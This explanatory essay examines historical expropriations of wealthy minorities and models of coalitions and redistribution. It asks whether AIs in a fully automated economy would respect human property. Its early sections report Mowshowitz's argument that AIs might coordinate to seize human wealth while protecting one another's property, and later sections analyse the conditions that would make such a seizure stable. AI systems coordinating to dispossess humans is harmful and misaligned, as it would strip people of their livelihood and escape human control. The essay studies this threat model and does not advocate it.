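# Expropriation of Wealthy Minorities and Rentier Classes by the Numerous

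## The question and the cases that bear on it

Small groups that owned much of a society's land, trade or industry have repeatedly lost it to more numerous groups that controlled the state. The revolutionary assemblies in France took the estates of the Catholic Church, and then those of nobles and others who had fled abroad. The Ottoman government stripped Armenians of their homes and businesses while deporting and killing them, and Nazi Germany robbed Europe's Jews before and during their murder. Soviet officials dispossessed the better-off peasants they called kulaks. Idi Amin expelled Uganda's Asians in 1972, and Robert Mugabe's government took most of Zimbabwe's white-owned commercial farms from 2000 onward. By contrast, Malaysia's government set out in 1971 to move a larger share of business to Malays, without any general seizure of Chinese-owned firms, and most white South Africans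 kept their property after losing their monopoly of political power in 1994.

Writers on artificial intelligence discuss this history because it may bear on a future in which AIs do nearly all the work and humans live on what they own. Humans would then be the wealthy minority, and it is unclear whether they would be allowed to keep their wealth.

### An economy that does not need human work

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Patel on inequality after full automation, gives a recent statement of the scenario. Until now, they argue, capital and labor have been complements. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so as owners accumulate hammers, the return on each one falls and wages rise. This has kept capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20 and 40 percent. Once robots and computers can work without human help, extra machines stay useful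 however many there are, and their owners' share of income climbs toward 100 percent.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, put the turning point into a formula. They write the total thinking work available to an economy as

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

where H is human thinking work, AI is the machines' thinking work, β is a weight between 0 and 1, and ω measures how easily one can replace the other. If ω is below zero, S shrinks to nothing as H does: humans remain indispensable no matter how many AIs there are. If ω lies between zero and one, the AIs can supply S alone. Humans may still add something, but production no longer stops if they withdraw.

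Most people would enter such an economy with little to live on. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent held no stocks in 2022. They put the US Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one person has everything), at 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded stocks. So both the AIs and the many humans who own almost nothing could expropriate the human owners of capital. The historical cases bear on both possibilities, though the dispute described below is about the AIs.

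In late 2026, AI agents do a good deal of programming and telemarketing. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes a small San Francisco shop where an AI agent chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. Growiec and colleagues judged in September 2026 that full automation had not happened, and that AI's economic effects outside such narrow uses had so far been disappointing.

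### Whether an AI can own anything

No jurisdiction appears to let an AI hold title to property in its own right, although there seems to be no worldwide survey that would settle the question. This matters to the argument because an AI that owns nothing has no property of its own to lose if property rights weaken.

Delaware officials have come closest. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a plan for an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage day to day. (Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State; Nay runs the firm leading the public-private partnership behind the plan.) At the agent's direction, the company could hold and sell property, take on debts and go to court. But it would have a single member, a person or another legal entity, with a duty to keep it adequately funded. The trial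 would end after 30 months, and officials could suspend a company or ask a court to dissolve it. Quinn reports that as of November 19, 2026, the plan was still a draft and nobody had introduced it in the state's legislature. Argentina's government also has a bill for AI-run companies, and Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reported in August that the bill's supporters had revived the committee debate. But the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*. Both plans would let an AI run a business but make a human or an ordinary company responsible for it.

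Several American states have moved the other way. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces statutes in Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) that rule out legal personhood for AI, animals and nature. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, count at least four states with such bans and list holding property among the powers of a person. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) names three, including North Dakota, but Liebman found that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their bill before passing it. A Missouri senator's bill would bar AI from holding title to real estate, intellectual property or digital assets, according to Didonna (2026) in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*.

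### Retirees, or a rich group without power

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson compared humans living among vastly more capable machines to retirees choosing a country to live in. Someone forced to move abroad, he wrote, would look for a country that valued their skills and kept theft and violence in check. A retiree, with few skills left to sell, would mostly want the locals to be law-abiding enough to respect a newcomer's property. In his view, humans would likewise not need the machines to share their values, only to keep the law, and in an enormously rich economy human savings would buy a comfortable life at the margins. Hanson's confidence depends on the AIs using the same law to keep the peace with humans as they use among themselves.

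Replying to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, denied that this condition would hold. He expected that if humans did not lose their wealth quickly enough in other ways, AIs would coordinate to take it while still respecting one another's property. He said such seizures were common in the past when groups without power held a large share of the wealth.

His remark contains two historical claims that need different evidence. The first is that such takings were common. The second is that the takers stripped one group of its property while keeping property secure among themselves. If the second claim is right, Hanson's condition is weak, because a law can reliably protect most people while giving a few no protection. If takings instead tended to spread from the first victims to everyone else, takers had a reason to hold back, and AIs might have the same reason.

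### Owners, traders and skills

Expropriation is the taking of property by a state or a crowd without the owner's consent, with or without compensation. A landowner who is paid the full market price has still been expropriated if she had no power to refuse. Nationalization occurs when an expropriation or a forced purchase puts a firm or a resource under state ownership.

The people who lose their property in these histories earned their living in different ways. A rentier, such as a landlord or bondholder, lives on income from property rather than work. A commercially dominant minority, which the legal scholar Amy Chua calls a "market-dominant minority", is an ethnic or religious minority whose share of business ownership far exceeds its share of the population. Scholars call such a group a middleman minority when it concentrates in trade, moneylending or brokerage between other groups. Whoever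 takes an absentee landlord's field gets everything the landlord contributed, but a shopkeeper in Kampala in 1970 also knew suppliers, extended credit and kept accounts, and the person who took the shop did not acquire those skills and relationships with it.

Skills and knowledge, which economists call "human capital", are harder to concentrate or seize than the capital people own. Growiec and colleagues note that everyone has exactly one brain and has to do its work in person, which spreads skills fairly widely, whereas capital can accumulate without limit and pass to heirs. Soldiers can occupy a factory, but its engineer can leave with her training. Expelled traders have often started again elsewhere because they kept their skills. People who lost their capital in a fully automated economy could not start again this way, because nobody would need what they know. Trammell and Patel observe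 that a family that squandered its capital in such an economy could essentially never recover, and the same would hold for a family whose capital someone else took.

### Four outcomes

"Losing one's property" covers fates so unlike one another that a count which lumps them together is of little use.

Redistribution shifts part of the owners' wealth, or of its future growth, to other people through taxes, quotas or paid purchase by the state, but the owners stay in place and remain owners. Confiscation takes most of their property for little or no payment, though they may stay in the country. Expulsion forces them out, usually without most of what they had. The last outcome is killing, by massacre or through deportation and hunger.

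Redistribution and confiscation differ by degree. Trammell and Patel favor a steeply progressive tax on capital, which most people would call redistribution. They also discuss requiring the rich to spend a minimum amount each year, and concede that if the state confiscated any amount left unspent below that minimum, the rule would amount to a 100 percent tax on saving above a certain level.

Hanson's forecast could hold even with a great deal of redistribution. If the economy grew a thousandfold, human fortunes grew with it, and the state then took 99 percent of them, the owners would still be ten times richer than when they started. But after confiscation, people with no skills to sell would depend on charity for food. Ottoman Armenians and European Jews suffered several of the possible outcomes within a few years, so mild early treatment is poor evidence that later treatment will be mild.

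### Six possible protections

Six things might have kept a wealthy minority's property safe, and the cases allow some test of each.

The most obvious protection is having skills that the takers need. If they know that the farms or shops will fail without the people who run them, they have a reason to leave those people alone, or at least to pay them to stay. Humans would lose this protection by definition once ω in the formula above rose past zero. How worrying that loss is depends on how well skills protected the people who had them. If rulers regularly drove out farmers and merchants they needed, then skills gave little protection, and the retiree is not much worse off than the worker.

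The ability to leave protects owners because trying to tax or seize their wealth may drive it away. How well it protects them depends on asset mobility, meaning how easily they can move their wealth out of reach. Owners cannot move land, but they can slowly move a factory by no longer repairing it and building the next one abroad. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal capital in two countries who sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5 percent a year, the favored country takes around a decade to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. At 100 percent, a rate they think a fully automated economy could come closer to, it takes less than a year.

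An outside protector is a foreign state, court, lender or ally able to punish an expropriation. Foreign oil companies often had one in their home governments, while many resident minorities had none, or had one that did not act. A minority may also have allies within the majority who would lose by its ruin, such as employees, customers, business partners, or politicians who depend on its money. Yet such people can profit from a seizure too, most obviously debtors whose creditors disappear.

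Constitutional guarantees are legal promises that the state will not take property, or will pay for what it takes. They are weak because the stronger party cannot bind itself to keep a promise later, which is known as the commitment problem. Whoever controls the legislature, the courts and the army can rewrite the guarantee, so it helps only if they would lose something by breaking it.

That deterrent could be the fear of being next, the worry among those who take part in an expropriation that others will use the precedent against them. Hanson's argument depends on this fear more than on any of the other five, and it is hard to observe directly because people who hold back from a seizure seldom record why.

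### What each kind of evidence can show

Game theory and economic models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how large a majority or how mobile the assets must be before expropriation is no longer profitable, but they cannot show that any real majority met those assumptions.

Cross-country records of nationalized oil fields, mines and plantations come closest to showing how often expropriation happens, because they cover many states over many decades. Their limitation is that the owners were mostly foreign companies. Unlike a family that loses its only farm, a company that loses a mine in one country still has its other mines, a head office and an embassy to turn to.

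Statistical studies of violence against commercial minorities compare towns or years with crowd attacks to those without. They are the best evidence on causes because researchers can use them to test whether attacks were rarer where the minority's services were harder to replace. But riots, in which crowds burn shops in a night, differ from decrees, under which officials transfer the titles and run the shops for years.

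Case histories include details missing from the statistics, such as who proposed the taking, what the takers expected to gain, and whether anyone warned them. They can also refute strong claims. A single minority that lost everything despite having indispensable skills shows that skills do not guarantee safety, but not that the skills made no difference, since the owners might have lost everything sooner without them.

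A larger problem with the cases listed at the start of this section is that most of them are famous because somebody seized the property. Ten seizures could be ten out of twelve wealthy minorities or ten out of a thousand, and the ten histories would read the same either way. A trait that all ten victims shared, such as having no army, proves nothing until someone checks how many undisturbed minorities also had no army. Historians write few books about quiet decades. Malaysia and South Africa show that restraint is possible, but they too are well known for how they turned out, so adding them does not make the list a representative sample. Mowshowitz's word "commonly" is a claim about a rate, and histories chosen this way cannot establish one.

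Even if we knew the annual rate of expropriation, the total risk would depend on the length of time considered. A minority that faces a constant 1 percent risk each year will most likely keep its property through any given decade, but has about a 63 percent chance of losing it at some point within a century. Retirees need the law to protect their property for twenty or thirty years, while humans living on capital after full automation would need that protection for as long as they and their descendants lived.

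## Game theory on why a majority leaves property alone

A rich minority relies on other people to enforce the law that protects its property. The police officers, soldiers, jurors and clerks who protect a large estate seldom own one, and together with the voters they could take it. Because of the commitment problem, a constitutional guarantee alone cannot stop them, and it is not obvious why they would ever uphold it.

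Several game theorists argue that each person upholds the law because they expect everyone else to. This explains how a few owners can be safe among many stronger people, but not why the many don't settle on a law that protects everyone except those owners.

### Law as a shared expectation

Laws work by changing what people believe about one another. In themselves they are only ink on paper, as the economist Basu (2019) puts it in *The republic of beliefs*. Basu illustrated this with a small game in slides for a conference talk. Two players each choose whether to keep or break a rule, and a police officer chooses whether to ignore breaches or fine them. Each cell gives the two players' payoffs, then the officer's.

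| | Both keep the rule | One breaks it | Both break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer ignores breaches | 7 and 7; officer 0 | breaker 8, other 1; officer 2 | 2 and 2; officer 2 |
| Officer fines breaches | 7 and 7; officer 1 | breaker 6, other 1; officer 1 | 0 and 0; officer 1 |

If everyone expects the officer to fine rule-breakers, both players keep the rule, because breaking it would earn a player 6 instead of 7. While they keep it, the officer earns 1 by standing ready to fine and nothing by looking away. If everyone expects the officer to look away, a player who expects the other to break the rule gets 2 by breaking it too and only 1 by keeping it. Both then break it, and the officer does better to ignore them. Each pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone. Passing a law leaves the payoffs in the table unchanged, so it can change the outcome only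 by changing which pattern people expect.

*Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016) extends the argument to what it calls the "Game of Life", which includes every person and everything a person could do. Its only fixed rules are physical. If enough strong people try to lock someone up, they will succeed, whatever the law is. A country could pay 12.27 percent of its income in tax without any law requiring it, provided that judges and jailers acted as if there were one and expected to be punished if they didn't. People can also ignore a law that does exist, as in Connecticut, which banned contraceptives for many years while shops sold them openly.

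Mailath and colleagues give the example of Japanese Americans, who lost their property when the US government imprisoned them during the Second World War. The Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process of law. But as Mailath and colleagues describe it, every court up to the Supreme Court behaved as though this guarantee had an exception for people of Japanese ancestry during a war with Japan, so no amendment was needed.

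A guarantee can protect people far too weak to enforce it, as long as anyone tempted to rob them expects others to step in. If that expectation changes, the protection can vanish without any change in the law or in who is armed. A rule that protects all property is one equilibrium, but a rule that excludes a named group may be another.

A public announcement may be enough to move people between respecting a minority's property and taking it. McAdams and Nadler, in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, ran an experiment on disputes in which two people want the same thing and would both lose by fighting over it. According to the theory, the two tend to follow an outsider's statement about who should yield, even if the outsider cannot enforce it, because neither wants to stand firm against someone who now expects to win. In this way a court can protect a minority's shops, or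 a government can invite others to take them. Hadfield and Weingast stress that ordinary people do much of the punishing, for instance by refusing to deal with an offender, and that they need a common standard of what counts as an offense. If that standard doesn't count robbing a minority as an offense, neighbors have no shared basis for punishing it.

### The fear of being next

Robin Hanson has proposed a reason for the majority to keep the rule that protects everyone. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay about a future in which people copy human minds into computers, he asked why short people do not rise up one night and kill the tall. He answered that they could not tell where the killing would end, since blond people might be killed the following week, and that short people also have tall friends. He thought violence was more common where geography or culture keeps groups apart,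 such as in wars between neighboring nations and revolts by slaves and ethnic minorities.

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), Hanson wrote that everyone else could in principle agree to kill or enslave the retirees or the idle rich. Reaching such an agreement is hard, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. People who have organized one taking can also organize another more easily, which leaves each of them in more danger than before. Agreeing to rob a well-integrated group is harder still, because its members would hear of the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it, and suggest some other group to rob instead.

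Guive Assadi restates the argument with an American example in *The case for AI property rights*. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all rights, and they would easily win a civil war if Alaska resisted. Assadi accepts that they don't do this partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but he puts more weight on how a seizure would reduce confidence in property everywhere else.

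That loss of confidence would do harm in two ways. First, any state could be the next target. Second, people who fear seizure stop working and investing, so even someone whose property is never seized finds less to buy. He argues that this happened when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and requisitioned food under War Communism.

Alaska is an easier test of a majority's restraint than it looks. Seizing $1 trillion from Alaska would give each of the roughly 340 million people in the other states about $3,000, once, and they might have to fight a war for it. The small gain could explain their restraint. Alaskans also differ from other Americans in little besides where they live, so people in Wyoming couldn't be confident that the reasons for robbing Alaska would never apply to them. A minority that owned half the country's businesses and practiced a different religion would be a richer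 target, and the majority would find it easier to believe that the seizures would stop with that minority.

The damage to investment also depends on whether people expect their own property to be taken. Farmers stop planting when they expect to lose the crop, but a native farmer who is sure that the state will seize only foreigners' crops has no reason to stop. Assadi grants that his argument holds only if the takers would lose more than they gained by switching to another rule.

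### Coalitions that can remove their own members

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin worked out when takers would turn on one another. In their model each person has a fixed amount of power, such as guns or followers. Any group with more than half the power of those still present can eliminate everybody else, and the losers' power disappears with them. A group among the survivors can then do the same, and nobody can make a binding promise not to. Each person wants above all to survive. Their second preference is to be in a coalition with as little total power as possible, because the members divide the spoils in proportion to power.

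A coalition is stable if it contains no smaller stable group with more than half of the coalition's total power. The definition refers to itself, so applying it means starting with the smallest coalitions. One person alone is stable. A pair with unequal power is unstable because the stronger member has more than half of the pair's power and can remove the weaker.

Suppose three people, A, B and C, have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them hold more than half of the total of 12, so any pair can eliminate the third person. If B and C eliminate A, C then holds 5 of the remaining 9, which is a majority, and eliminates B. A would be eliminated in the same way after joining B or C. The weaker member of any potential pair therefore refuses to form it, and all three survive.

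If a fourth person with power 10 arrives, the total rises to 22 and a group needs more than 11 to win. The newcomer cannot win alone, and anyone who allies with the newcomer is in danger. Even in a group with 4 and 5, the newcomer would hold more than half of the combined 19 and could remove them both. But 3, 4 and 5 have 12 together, so they rob and remove the newcomer, the strongest person in the society. They then stop and are safe from one another, because they are back in the situation where none of them dares to go further.

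With powers 1, 3, 4 and 5, a group needs more than 6.5 out of 13, and several coalitions have enough.

| Coalition | Total power | Does it hold together? |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 12 | Yes, as above |
| 1, 4, 5 | 10 | Yes: 5 is exactly half, so it cannot act alone, and any pair with a majority would break up |
| 1, 3, 5 | 9 | No: 5 is more than half |
| 1, 3, 4 | 8 | Yes: 4 is exactly half, and any pair with a majority would break up |
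| Any pair with enough power | 7 to 9 | No: the stronger removes the weaker |

Of the stable coalitions, the one made up of the people with powers 1, 3 and 4 has the least total power, and all three members prefer it. The person with power 4, for example, gets half the spoils there, compared with two-fifths in a coalition with 1 and 5 and a third in one with 3 and 5. The three therefore remove the person with power 5. The person with power 3 needs the weakest person to stay, because 4 could otherwise remove 3.

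This kind of safety is fragile. If the second-strongest person had power 4.1, they would have slightly more than half of the total power of 8.1 in the coalition with the people with powers 1 and 3, so that coalition would no longer hold. The people with powers 1, 4.1 and 5 would then remove the person with power 3 instead.

An owner with no power does not affect these balances. Suppose someone with a large estate and power 0 lives alongside the people with powers 3, 4 and 5. Those three hold all the power both before and after they take the estate, so each remains exactly as safe, and the danger that keeps them from attacking one another gives them no reason to spare the owner. A little power may not help either. An owner with power 0.1 still cannot tip any balance among the other three, and they still do best to take the estate and stop. The person with power 1 in the previous example survived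 only because the others happened to be so evenly matched.

The model leaves out much of what Hanson had in mind. It assumes that people can agree on a victim without difficulty and that the first taking does not make the next one easier to arrange. When powers are nearly but not exactly equal, a group of three is stable but a group of four is not, because three of them can remove the fourth and stop. The next stable sizes are 7, 15 and 31. If the fifty states were nearly equal in power, 31 of them would therefore strip the other 19. If the target were Alaska alone, some states would have good reason to defend it, because 49 is not a stable size and they might be among the next 18. American politics looks nothing like this, presumably because agreement is hard to reach, families and firms extend across state lines, and the army does not belong to the states. Even so, the calculation exposes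 a gap in the fear-of-being-next argument. A series of takings can end at a stable group, and people who can see that they will be in it have much less to fear.

### A ruler who shares the proceeds

In many historical seizures, a government took the property while other citizens stood by, often receiving some of the proceeds. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defense of rights against a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, assigned numerical payoffs to his game and had people play it.

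A ruler faces two citizens, A and B. If the ruler robs A, A loses 6. Half of that is wasted, and the ruler collects the other 3, of which B may receive 1 as a bribe. The robbery fails only if A and B both resist, and each citizen who resists loses 1 whether or not the robbery fails. If they play only once, B will not resist, because B would have to turn down the bribe and lose another 1 to help A. A expects this and does not resist either.

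Weingast showed that the outcome can change when the game goes on indefinitely. Suppose A and B each resist every robbery for as long as the other has always done so. If either ever stands by, they stop helping each other, and the ruler robs both from then on. By standing by, B is better off by 2 in the current round and worse off by 6 in every later one. Let δ be the weight B gives to a payoff one round later, compared with the same payoff now. B resists if

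6δ / (1 − δ) > 2,

which is true whenever δ is above 1/4. Even a rather shortsighted bystander would resist on these terms. The ruler expects this and robs nobody.

The same numbers allow a much worse outcome. The ruler can rob A in every round while B takes the bribe, and both citizens would resist only if the ruler robbed them both. B is never robbed and has no reason to expect it. Whether B defends A therefore depends on whether B sees the robbery of A as a sign that B will be robbed too.

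Cason and Mui add that a ruler can use the fear of being robbed next to deter people from defending a victim. The ruler robs A for as long as B cooperates, and switches to robbing B if B resists. Even if B dislikes the robbery enough to accept a loss to stop it, B may hold back out of doubt that A would do the same for B.

In an experiment, 378 students at two universities played repeated versions of the game for money, with neutral labels in place of words like "ruler" and "victim". The students playing the ruler soon learned to divide the citizens. In the first ten rounds, the citizens jointly defeated 69 percent of attempts to rob both of them at once. After that, 95.5 percent of robberies had a single target. The rulers also punished bystanders who interfered. In nine of the eight-round games where robbery persisted, only the bystander had resisted at the outset, and in eight of those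 nine the ruler turned on that bystander. But resistance could still work. Of 30 eight-round games in which the ruler tried to rob one citizen and later gave up, the bystander had resisted in 26.

Repetition reduced robbery compared with a single meeting, but the rulers still chose to rob one citizen and bribe the other at least half the time. Two changes helped more. Bystanders resisted more often when the ruler couldn't see which citizen had resisted. Joint resistance also became more common when the citizens could exchange private messages before acting. The bystander's message mattered most, since a victim who knew that no help was coming could avoid the cost of resisting. Real bystanders would have much more at stake than these students and would know more about the victim. The citizens in the laboratory differed only in their labels, A and B, so a bystander could easily imagine being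 the victim. A bystander of a different race or religion from the victim might find that harder.

A powerless owner is as vulnerable here as among the coalitions of 3, 4 and 5. In Weingast's equilibrium, B defends A because B will need A's help when the ruler tries to rob B. If A's resistance has no effect, A has no help to offer, and B loses no ally by letting the ruler rob A.

### When the fear restrains takers

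People fear being next only if they are unsure who will be next, and that depends on how the takers define their victims. Height is a poor basis for seizure because almost everyone is taller than somebody, so almost anyone could be next. Ancestry works much better for the takers. In 1942 an American with no Japanese relatives could support the treatment of Japanese Americans and be fairly sure that the same policy would never reach her. Wealth lies somewhere between the two. No natural line separates the rich from the comfortable, so the owner of one shop has reason to worry when the owner of twenty loses his. But a legislature can draw a line, for example at estates above a certain size, and smaller owners need not worry if they believe it won't move.

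Integration helps a minority partly because marriages, partnerships and debts with the majority leave many people unsure which side they would be on, or certain that they would lose something either way.

People can also be wrong about where the line will stay. Assadi recalls Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor known for the poem about those who did not speak out until the persecutors came for them. Niemöller at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident when the regime moved against Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, some of them members of his own congregation. Assadi concludes that people protect themselves by respecting other people's rights. The story is at least as good an example of how fear can fail to protect people, since Niemöller felt none while the line seemed clear, and by the time he did, the regime was much harder to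 resist.

The fear also depends on the takers not already being safe from one another. Institutions that protect property within a ruling group can therefore leave outsiders worse off. Myerson, in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), argues that a strong leader needs a court or council where supporters can jointly judge how he treats them, because otherwise they cannot trust his promises. Guimaraes and Sheedy (2015), in *Guarding the Guardians*, find that rulers can commit to respecting rights only by sharing power more widely than they would later like. People who receive a share under the existing order will then defend it. Both arguments explain how barons might make their estates safe from a king. They give much less reason to expect safety for a moneylender with no seat on the council, because the barons can now rob him with less fear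 of what the king will do to them next.

Where no such institutions exist, members of a ruling group are often insecure. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, count palace coups and the collapse of the supporting coalition among the main dangers to dictators. But general insecurity does not protect a minority's property. A colonel who already expects a purge loses nothing by joining a seizure unless the seizure makes the purge more likely, and he may want the money in case he has to flee.

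Takers must also be able to count on one another when they break the rules. Apolte (2022), in *A theory of autocratic transition by government leaders*, models how a government gets officials to coordinate on acts the constitution forbids, and finds that public support for a populist leader, corruption and a weak separation of powers all make this coordination easier. A popular campaign against a well-defined minority therefore helps the takers because each official can expect the others to go along with it, and can also expect to stay outside the group whose property is at risk.

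People who take others' property may still suffer for it, even when they are in no danger of losing their own. Assadi argues that when Andrew Jackson's administration broke its treaties with the Cherokees and took their land, other tribes had less reason to trust American offers, and the wars that followed were longer and costlier. He does not suggest that white landowners began to fear for their own titles. They were clearly distinguished from the Cherokees, and the courts and legislatures they controlled protected them from one another.

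## Economic models of inequality, movable assets and expropriation

A majority whose members feel safe from one another may still have a reason to leave the rich some of their wealth, because taking too much can shrink the economy the majority depends on. Economists include this effect in models of how much the poor would take from the rich and when they would revolt instead of voting for a tax. In the simplest models, owners lose more when incomes are more unequal and when they cannot move their wealth abroad. These models fit the historical record only partly, and they fit worst for land, which Latin American dictators seized more of than elected governments did.

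### The tax the median voter wants

Suppose a country taxes all income at one rate and divides the proceeds equally among its people. Anyone with a below-average income gets back more than they pay, at least while the tax does little damage. This includes the median voter, the person in the middle of the income distribution, because a few very high incomes pull the average above the median. If people vote on the rate by majority, the median voter's preferred rate wins because no majority wants a higher or lower one. Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, concluded that government grows when average income rises relative to the income of the decisive voter. Giving poorer people the vote has the same effect because the decisive voter is then someone poorer.

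The median voter does not want to take everything, because taxes discourage work and investment. Daron Acemoglu's lecture notes, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2026), express this by giving a voter with income y an after-tax income of

(1 − τ)y + (τ − C(τ))ȳ

where τ is the tax rate, ȳ is average income and C(τ) is the share of national income that the tax wastes. The waste grows faster as the rate rises. The voter wants to raise the tax until the next small increase would cost as much as it brought in, which happens when

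C′(τ) = 1 − y/ȳ.

If the waste is τ², for example, the preferred rate is (1 − y/ȳ)/2. A median voter with 80 percent of the average income wants a tax of 10 percent, and one with 20 percent of the average wants 40 percent. Even a voter with no income would stop at 50 percent, because a higher rate would leave less money to hand out.

This reason for restraint is weaker for land taxes and sudden seizures. Land does not disappear when a government taxes it, so a land tax wastes little. A sudden seizure cannot discourage work that people have already done, although it may make them wary of working and investing afterward. The model therefore better explains why voters might keep a yearly income tax moderate than why they would never seize an estate.

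Tests often reject the prediction that greater inequality leads to larger government, as Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017) note in *Inequality and the Size of Government*. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?*, a study of US states from 1979 to 1991, found little evidence that states spent a larger share of income on redistribution as inequality grew. Luo et al. suggest that the prediction holds when inequality comes from differences in people's productivity at work, but that inequality in capital income leads to smaller government if capital is hard to tax.

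### When revolt pays

People without a vote can still threaten the rich. Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), described a society in which a rich elite governs and makes concessions when it fears a revolution. In the version that Acemoglu teaches, the rich receive a share θ of national income and the poor receive the rest, 1 − θ. A revolt always succeeds. It permanently destroys a share μ of the economy, leaves the rich with nothing and lets the poor divide the remaining 1 − μ. They gain from it if

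1 − μ > 1 − θ, or θ > μ.

The number of poor people cancels out, because the same people divide the income before and after.

Suppose a country has a national income of 100 a year, of which the rich receive 60 (θ = 0.6), and a revolt would destroy 30 (μ = 0.3). Revolting would raise the poor's income from 40 to 70, making them 75 percent better off even though the country as a whole would be 30 percent poorer. If a revolt destroyed 70 instead, the poor would end up with 30 and would be better off not revolting.

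Some of the protections discussed earlier raise μ, because a revolt destroys more if farms fail without the people who run them or if a seizure frightens everyone else out of investing. But the richer the owners are, the more damage their removal must do to keep them safe. Owners who receive 60 percent of the income are safe only if a revolt would destroy at least 60 percent of the economy, and the loss of their skills is unlikely to do that much damage.

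The model makes revolt easier than it is. Acemoglu assumes that the poor share the gains equally, which sets aside the problem that each would prefer to let others fight. He represents the difficulty of organizing by varying μ, the share that a revolt would destroy. In most years μ equals 1, so a revolt would destroy everything and nobody attempts one. Occasionally the poor organize, and μ drops to a value such as 0.3.

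### Promises that lapse when the danger passes

In a year when the poor could revolt, the rich might try to buy them off. If the rich handed over 30 every year from then on, the poor would have 70 without fighting, and the rich would keep 30 instead of losing everything. But the rich have little reason to keep paying once the danger has passed, so this time they have the commitment problem.

Suppose, for example, that taxes cause no waste, the poor can revolt in one year out of ten on average, and everyone values income a year from now at 90 percent of the same income today. The extra 30 a year from a revolt is then worth 300 today. If the rich pay only in the dangerous years, when the poor can revolt, they can offer at most their whole income of 60 each time. The poor would get 60 now and later payments worth 54 today, or 114 in all, so they revolt. Such payments could prevent a revolt only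 if at least 44 percent of years were dangerous.

Owners can be in more danger from people who rarely manage to organize than from people who can do so often. Those who rarely get the chance must use it when it comes, because they cannot count on being able to hold owners to a promise later.

The rich may also keep paying in quiet years if they expect that stopping would lead the poor to revolt at the next opportunity. Acemoglu shows that this makes larger promises believable, within limits. In the example, a steady payment of 30 narrowly fails. The rich would have an income worth 300 today if they kept paying, but about 316 if they stopped in a quiet year and kept 60 a year until the next dangerous one. They could credibly promise 25 in quiet years and 55 in dangerous ones, and the poor would accept. If dangerous years came only once in twenty, no schedule of payments would satisfy both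 sides.

A more lasting solution is for the rich to give up the power to break the promise. In the model, they do this by extending the vote, after which the poor majority sets the tax every year. Whether the vote is enough to prevent a revolt depends on how wasteful taxes are. If the rich are a tenth of the population and the waste is τ², as before, voters would choose a tax of 28 percent and gain about 7 a year from it, far less than the 30 they could get by revolting. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining its economics prize to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, names the commitment problem as a reason harmful institutions often persist.

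### Owners who can leave

The owners in these examples cannot leave. In *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), Carles Boix argued that owners' ability to move their wealth matters alongside inequality. Suppose holding her wealth abroad would cost an owner a share c of her income each year, perhaps because it would earn a lower return there. She keeps it at home as long as the tax takes no more than c. Since a majority that sets a higher rate collects nothing from her, it will choose c or its preferred rate, whichever is lower. A landowner cannot move her fields, so her taxes have no such cap.

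With waste of τ², the majority would choose these rates:

| | Median income is 80% of average | Median income is 20% of average |
|---|---|---|
| Owners can leave at a cost of 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Owners hold land | 10% | 40% |

Greater inequality quadruples the tax on landowners but raises the tax on owners of mobile assets by only half. If forcibly keeping the poor from voting cost the rich 20 percent of their income, only the landowners in the unequal country would find it worthwhile. Boix therefore expects democracy where incomes are fairly equal or wealth can move, and bitter class conflict where wealth is both unequal and immobile. His examples include the early agrarian democracies of Norway, Switzerland and the northeastern United States, and the failure of democracy in countries with a powerful landowning class.

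Mobility also reduces what rebels can win. In the country with an income of 100, suppose the rich could move half of their 60 abroad before a revolt. The rebels would be left with 100 − 30 − 30 = 40, the same as they had before. If a fraction m of the owners' income escapes, the rebels gain from revolt only when θ(1 − m) exceeds μ.

How mobile an asset is can change over time. A mining company can choose among countries before it digs a shaft, but it can't move the mine afterward, which weakens its bargaining position with the host government. Depositors can move their money abroad within hours unless the state controls foreign exchange. Owners also need a country that will accept their money and, often, let them in. A government that expects them to flee can block transfers and departures first, so wealth that is normally mobile may be trapped when its owners most need to move it. Threatening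 to leave also gives owners leverage only until they go, because they then have little influence over the property they left behind.

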